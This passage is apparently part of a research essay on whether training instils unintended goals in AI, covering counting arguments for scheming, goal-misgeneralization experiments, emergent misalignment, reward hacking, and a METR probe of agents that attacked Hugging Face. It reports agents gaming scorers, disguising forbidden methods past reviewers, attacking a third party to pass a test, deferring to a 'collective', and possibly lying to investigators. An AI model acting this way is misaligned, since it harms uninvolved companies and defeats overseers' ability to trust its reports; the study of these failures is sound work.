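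Another part became harder to test. If a system with the wrong goal behaves well until it is powerful, its good behaviour today is weak evidence about its goal. Barnett predicted that over the next few years models would become much better at acting on their own while staying about as willing to accept correction. His opponent asked whether their predictions differed at any point before it was too late, and suspected that they didn't. Barnett could reasonably find this frustrating, but the same difficulty limits his own evidence. If both views predict obedience, observing it does little to support either.

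Turner raised a related problem in the discussion below *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that people who say GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them should explain how they know, and what would be different if they were wrong. One reader replied that a language model outputs only probabilities for the next piece of text, and that programmers decide what to do with them. That is true, but it doesn't explain what produces those probabilities. Until someone can say what a preference inside a network would look like, neither Turner's opponents nor Barnett can settle whether GPT-4 has the right ones.

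Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, avoided the puzzle by granting that current models do care about people's preferences. He said the question had always been whether powerful AIs would care robustly, which would require them to generalise correctly, have no other goals that got in the way, and stay that way under much stronger optimisation. One thing he said would change his mind was a language model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without extra input or output filters. Developers could try to build such a model long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

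## 2021 to 2026: how well the premise is supported by argument and experiment

After language models made it easier to state what people want, the case for conflicting goals depended more on $q$, the chance that training instils a different goal even when the objective is right. People have tried to judge how large $q$ is by counting the goals that would fit the training data and, since 2021, by running experiments, at first on small agents playing simple games.

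### Counting possible goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, sets out the usual form of a counting argument. If there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives a short version to explain why an AI would pursue anything other than what it was trained for: there are many ways to perform well in training. Hubinger and colleagues made much the same argument in 2019.

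*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) works out a version of the argument for the most worrying case, which it calls "scheming". A schemer performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, which is close to deceptive alignment. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as the coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these would give it a reason to score well now and gain power later. In that sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training.

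In the red-door maze, the training data rule out most goals, since an agent that wanted blue things, for example, would score badly. Only a few goals remain, such as reaching doors or reaching red things. But if an AI understands its training and plans far enough ahead, the data may rule out hardly any goals.

Carlsmith doesn't fully trust his own argument. Inferring the chance of getting a schemer from the number of schemers is easy if training is about equally likely to pick each model, but he sees no good reason to assume that. Similarly, if someone doesn't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, learning that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't help much, because Bob may just like Mexican food.

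He also gives a numerical example. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal that scores well, and each step of training can halve the set of candidates. After $k$ steps that work against scheming, the odds of a schemer are

$$2^{100-k} : 1,$$

so a hundred such steps bring the odds down to even. A large training run may have more than a million steps. The ratio is invented, as he says, but it shows that even an enormous count can be a small obstacle. The steps have to work against scheming, though, and they will do so only if schemers score worse or are harder for training to produce. Carlsmith thinks they might score worse because scheming takes effort, as Hubinger and colleagues had also suggested.

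He is persuaded by a looser argument, which he calls hazy and unprincipled. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than people, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained on varied, lengthy tasks with roughly 2023 methods. This isn't an estimate of $q$, since a model could have the wrong goal without scheming, or could scheme because of a bad objective.

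### Why the count needs weights

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to answer all the problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the ways that get the 992 training problems right get most of the others wrong. Someone who reasoned from these counts would wrongly predict that the network had memorised its examples and would fail on new ones.

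Some networks fit their training data but fail on other examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks scored nearly perfectly in training but under 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that scored 98.5%. So training strongly favors some networks over others, and those it favors often do what people want.

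Belrose and Pope conclude that neither strict nor hazy counting arguments support predictions of scheming, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Some readers thought the two had refuted only a careless kind of counting. One pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so someone who counts settings instead of functions would predict that networks will generalise.

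A rough calculation supports this reply. Suppose a learner halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to write it down. The chance that a table filled with random answers matches all 992 training problems is

$$19{,}999^{-992}\approx 2^{-14{,}173}.$$

If a rule for addition takes 1,000 bits to write down, its weight is about $2^{-1000}$, and it outweighs all the matching tables combined by a factor of around $2^{13{,}000}$. The length of the rule is a guess, but any rule much shorter than 14,000 bits would still outweigh them. A count that weights hypotheses by simplicity therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

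The same calculation doesn't rescue the red-door agent. Wanting doors and wanting red things are both short rules that fit every example, so

$$\frac{P(\text{red}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{door}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{w_{\text{red}}}{w_{\text{door}}},$$

where each $w$ is the weight training gave that goal beforehand. More mazes with red doors leave this ratio where it was. Belrose and Pope's example shows that training can beat an astronomical number of complicated alternatives, but a wrong goal may be as simple as the right one, or simpler.

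One commenter argued that a schemer could have any goal and still fit the training problems, because an AI with any long-term goal would do best by giving the right answers for now. The commenter granted that this applies only to an AI already able to plan and deceive, and that counting compatible goals is of very little use if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons. A preference for quick computation would also make schemers less likely, because they have to keep track of both the truth and the story they are telling. Nobody in the discussion could say how large that effect is.

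Another reader asked what counting the possible goals adds once they are weighted by how likely training is to produce them. That seems the right question, because we hardly need the count if we know those likelihoods, and we can't learn them from the count.

Belrose and Pope also object that talk of an AI's "real" goal may be misleading. In their view, a goal is a convenient description of a pattern in behaviour, not something stored in a separate part of the network. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to suggest plans for operations, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice suit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. This system has an explicit inner objective. But if it considered more and more plans, they expect it would find odd ones that fool the scorer, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than clever schemes to prevent lawsuits.

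They may be right about that system, since its scorer uses only the features that separated risky plans from safe ones in the past, but patients could be harmed either way. Treating goals as patterns in behaviour does not refute the broad claim of inner misalignment, because a harmful pattern could appear in situations that training never covered. But it makes it harder to argue that a simple inner objective would lead to a coherent plan for taking over.

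### Agents that ran past the coin

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on a comparison with evolution and offering no theory that data could refute. But researchers can test the broad claim by training an agent on the right reward and then changing its surroundings. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say they were the first to demonstrate what they call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

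In their best-known experiment, the researchers trained agents to play CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents ran past it, though they still got past enemies and obstacles skilfully. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

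They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Changing just 2% of levels made the agents run past the coin far less often, and more variety reduced this further. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay took this as evidence against the simple counting argument, since the agents could have learned any number of strange rules that fitted those extra levels but learned to go for the coin.

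In a less encouraging experiment, they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in progressively larger regions around that corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already an unreliable guide to the cheese. So a few varied examples may be enough in one game but not in a similar one.

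In a third experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, excluding runs where the red line blocked its path. In similar mazes, Brown and Young's agents favoured shape over colour. The weights in the earlier ratio therefore seem to vary with the network and the task, so it is risky to apply either result to another system. It also isn't clear that choosing the gem was a mistake, because nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered.

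The last game comes from Barnett's 2019 suggestion about keys. The agent earns a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. This is a small example of what Ngo predicted in 2020, that agents would come to want things that are merely useful for getting reward.

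Langosco and colleagues also define the failure formally. Let $\tau$ be the agent's path through the new environment. The agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward and

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

where the left side is the probability of that path averaged over agents pursuing various goals, and the right side is its probability averaged over fixed routines that pursue nothing. They tried this on a small grid. When a policy kept walking to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a 99.99% chance that it was pursuing a goal. When a policy had memorised one route and got lost, the test gave about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger environments, so it is more useful for saying what the claim means than for checking a modern AI.

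There may be ways to correct such an agent without rewarding it in the new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained with the coin at the end of the level, then kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, with no information about reward there. It reportedly learned to go for the coin. But the method needs access to the new levels, and developers won't have that for a situation nobody has imagined.

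### Other agents and a language model

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues widened the definition to any system that learns and gave five more examples. Under their definition, the system's behaviour only has to fit some unintended goal while the system remains capable of the intended one. It doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

One of their examples arose by accident. Researchers at DeepMind had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a bot that already did so, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Unlike Bostrom's reinforcement learner, which pursued only reward, this agent kept following the bot even though it could observe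 its reward falling.

In another game, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained for 25 steps at a time nearly always had monsters around them, so they learned to value shields. When the game lasted 200 steps, the monsters were often gone, but these agents kept collecting shields even though this meant collecting fewer apples. They had never received a reward for a shield, so the training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. The 2019 paper made this point in theory with its lamp and button example. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time behaved almost exactly like agents trained for 200, because they had seen what happens once the monsters are gone.

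A third agent never stopped learning. It earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As it got better at cutting, it usually destroyed the whole forest, and it then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut less. In versions where the trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone, the agent wiped them out for good. The agent may not have known how trees grow, rather than having the wrong goal. Either way, the result bears on Christiano's hope that developers can keep training an AI as it improves, because further training helped only where the damage was reversible.

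The two language examples are weaker. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten sample conversations in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The samples were in the prompt and didn't change the model's weights, so this resembles training only loosely. In the other example, InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative and applied this to harmful requests too. But its developers had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may have rewarded such answers. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent.

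These experiments show that $q$ isn't zero. They don't show how large it is, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because the team designed many of its examples to fail. The team suggests measuring what share of the features that stay constant in training cause trouble when they change. A modern AI's training holds a great many things constant, and some of them, such as people's ability to switch it off, could change only once.

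### Bad examples that spread

In 2026, much of the work on large language models concerned failures that begin with something bad in training. In one such failure, called emergent misalignment, developers train a model further on a narrow subject, typically with examples of bad advice, and it starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects as well.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models with this kind of narrow training, in medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered each of 168 prompts from outside its subject eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. The study also measured whether training had made the misaligned answer in a prepared pair more likely relative to the other answer. Training had this effect in 149 of 150 comparisons on the main set and 27 of 30 on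 a smaller one. This likelihood measure is less independent than it looks, because the prepared answers came from the medical model.

The training signal was faulty here, since the models learned from examples nobody would want them to follow in use. But a model that gave bad medical advice and was sensible about everything else would have matched those examples as well as one that misbehaved generally. Something other than the objective therefore determined how far the fault spread, which fits the broad claim. Whether the models acquired a goal is less clear. They misbehaved in about a third of their answers or fewer, which might reflect a goal that is only sometimes active or a collection of bad habits.

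Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the missing factor. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow material equally well and stay better behaved elsewhere, but found no strong examples of this. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answer was afterwards. This is hopeful for developers, who may be able to prevent a failure they can predict. It also fits Belrose and Pope's view that training systematically favours some results over others, though here it favoured a bad one.

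Reward hacking starts from a flawed score instead of bad examples. A model finds a shortcut that raises its score without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces this to reducing complicated human values to a single number or a pass-or-fail check. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in mathematical reasoning. They found that the weights of models that took shortcuts changed direction much more during training than those of models that didn't. When they restricted training to directions taken from a clean run, the shortcuts appeared later and the models did better at the real task.

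This is outer misalignment, because the score rewarded the shortcut. But the survey argues that reward hacking in large models is no longer a set of isolated bugs, partly because these models can reason about how people evaluate them. A model that learns to satisfy faulty checks might keep trying to satisfy the check rather than the user, even when the check is sound. The formula $p+(1-p)q$ leaves this out because it treats the two failures as separate stages. If a bad objective in one part of training can produce a goal that persists in another, then better rewards would lower $q$ as well as $p$.

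### Correcting known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives the best evidence here that developers can correct such behaviour. In the study, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

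The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}.$$

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests of the same failure. A method that produced no gain on one of the tests therefore scored zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would have let a large gain on another test make up for it.

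For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a further test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. This resembles the CoinRun result, where game-playing agents needed some variety in training to learn the intended goal.

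Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to commercial practice. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through the full alignment training, scored 72% on the same tests.

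This is evidence against the view that $q$ is high because training can't steer behaviour, since fairly little data changed how models acted in conversations that the training hadn't covered. But the study doesn't identify what caused each failure, so we can't tell whether the methods repaired the effects of bad signals or replaced unintended goals. All the scores also measure behaviour, which a model with some other goal could fake, as Yudkowsky warns in item 17 of his list. In the work on larger models, the researchers did reject methods that made a model more aware of being tested, which removes one way of passing for the wrong reason.

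They also acknowledge the limits in their title. An agent can work only on a failure that someone already knows how to measure, and they didn't test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Some of the agents cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). For example, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, or disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. The rate is low, but it matters because the agents' task was to make other models more trustworthy.

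### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents had already found a way to cheat and wanted the scorer to accept it.

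On this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test, not out of hostility or a desire for power for its own sake. The case counts somewhat against Thorstad's objection that a slightly wrong goal needn't lead to serious conflict, because an ordinary goal led to an attack on a company unconnected to the test. The attack still fell far short of what the argument about AI risk predicts.

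It is less clear how the agents came to want this. If their training rewarded them whenever a checker accepted an answer, including wrong answers, they learned what training rewarded and the failure is outer. If the checks were sound, they learned to care about acceptance instead of solving the problem, and the failure is inner. Shah's puzzle about the programmers who click "accept" raises the same question, but this incident had a real victim. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, before its investigation, wanted someone to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

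Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose behavior doesn't fit a simple desire for reward. Its written reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". It put off an experiment that would make it fail its own test, then was apparently persuaded to run it. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. This agent may have acquired some loyalty to the group, or it may just have been following instructions from whoever gave them, as language models usually do.

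The evidence about motives comes largely from what the agents wrote. Three people couldn't read all of it in the time available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying about what it found, but they weren't confident they would have noticed a lie.

### Bad signals, learned goals and internal search

The table sorts these results by where the fault lay.

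| Result | What it shows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, cheese and keys (Langosco and colleagues) | Unintended learned goal | The reward was right, and the agents skilfully pursued something else. |
| Yellow gem or red line (Langosco and colleagues) | Neither clearly | Nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered. |
| Wrong-order bot and shields (Shah and colleagues) | Unintended learned goal | The reward was right, and the agents could have earned more of it. |
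| Tree-cutting (Shah and colleagues) | Neither clearly | The agent may not yet have learned how trees grow back. |
| Gopher and InstructGPT (Shah and colleagues) | Neither clearly | Gopher's examples weren't training, and InstructGPT's raters may have rewarded the fault. |
| Emergent misalignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Neither clearly | The examples were bad but didn't call for broad misbehaviour, and it may not amount to a goal. |
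| Shortcuts in mathematics (Deng and colleagues) | Bad training signal | The score rewarded the shortcut. |
| Ten corrected failures (Chen and colleagues) | Neither clearly | The tests measure behaviour and leave its cause open. |
| Hugging Face attack (METR) | Neither clearly | It isn't known what the agents' training rewarded. |

The clear cases of an unintended goal all come from small agents in games. Nobody has separated the two failures as cleanly in large language models, the most capable systems in the table, partly because human ratings and imperfect checks leave it uncertain what the training objective was.

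None of these results demonstrates a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense of a trained system that searches over options using its own internal objective. Langosco and colleagues state explicitly that their work doesn't. Shah and colleagues regard mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization and don't assume that their agents search. An agent that runs to the right, for example, may have learned only a strong tendency to do so.

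The CoinRun agent did contain something like an explicit evaluation. Its training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor's goal had been to reach whatever the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it kept going right. Training had produced two different wrong goals in one agent, and the actor's goal guided its behaviour even though the critic's looked more like a written objective.

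The Hugging Face agents come closer to the 2019 definition because they wrote out plans and compared them. But much of that search took place in text, and its aim may have come from the test they were taking or from other agents' messages. To show that a network has a mesa-objective, researchers would need to find the criterion it uses to compare plans, change that criterion, and see the network choose different plans as a result.
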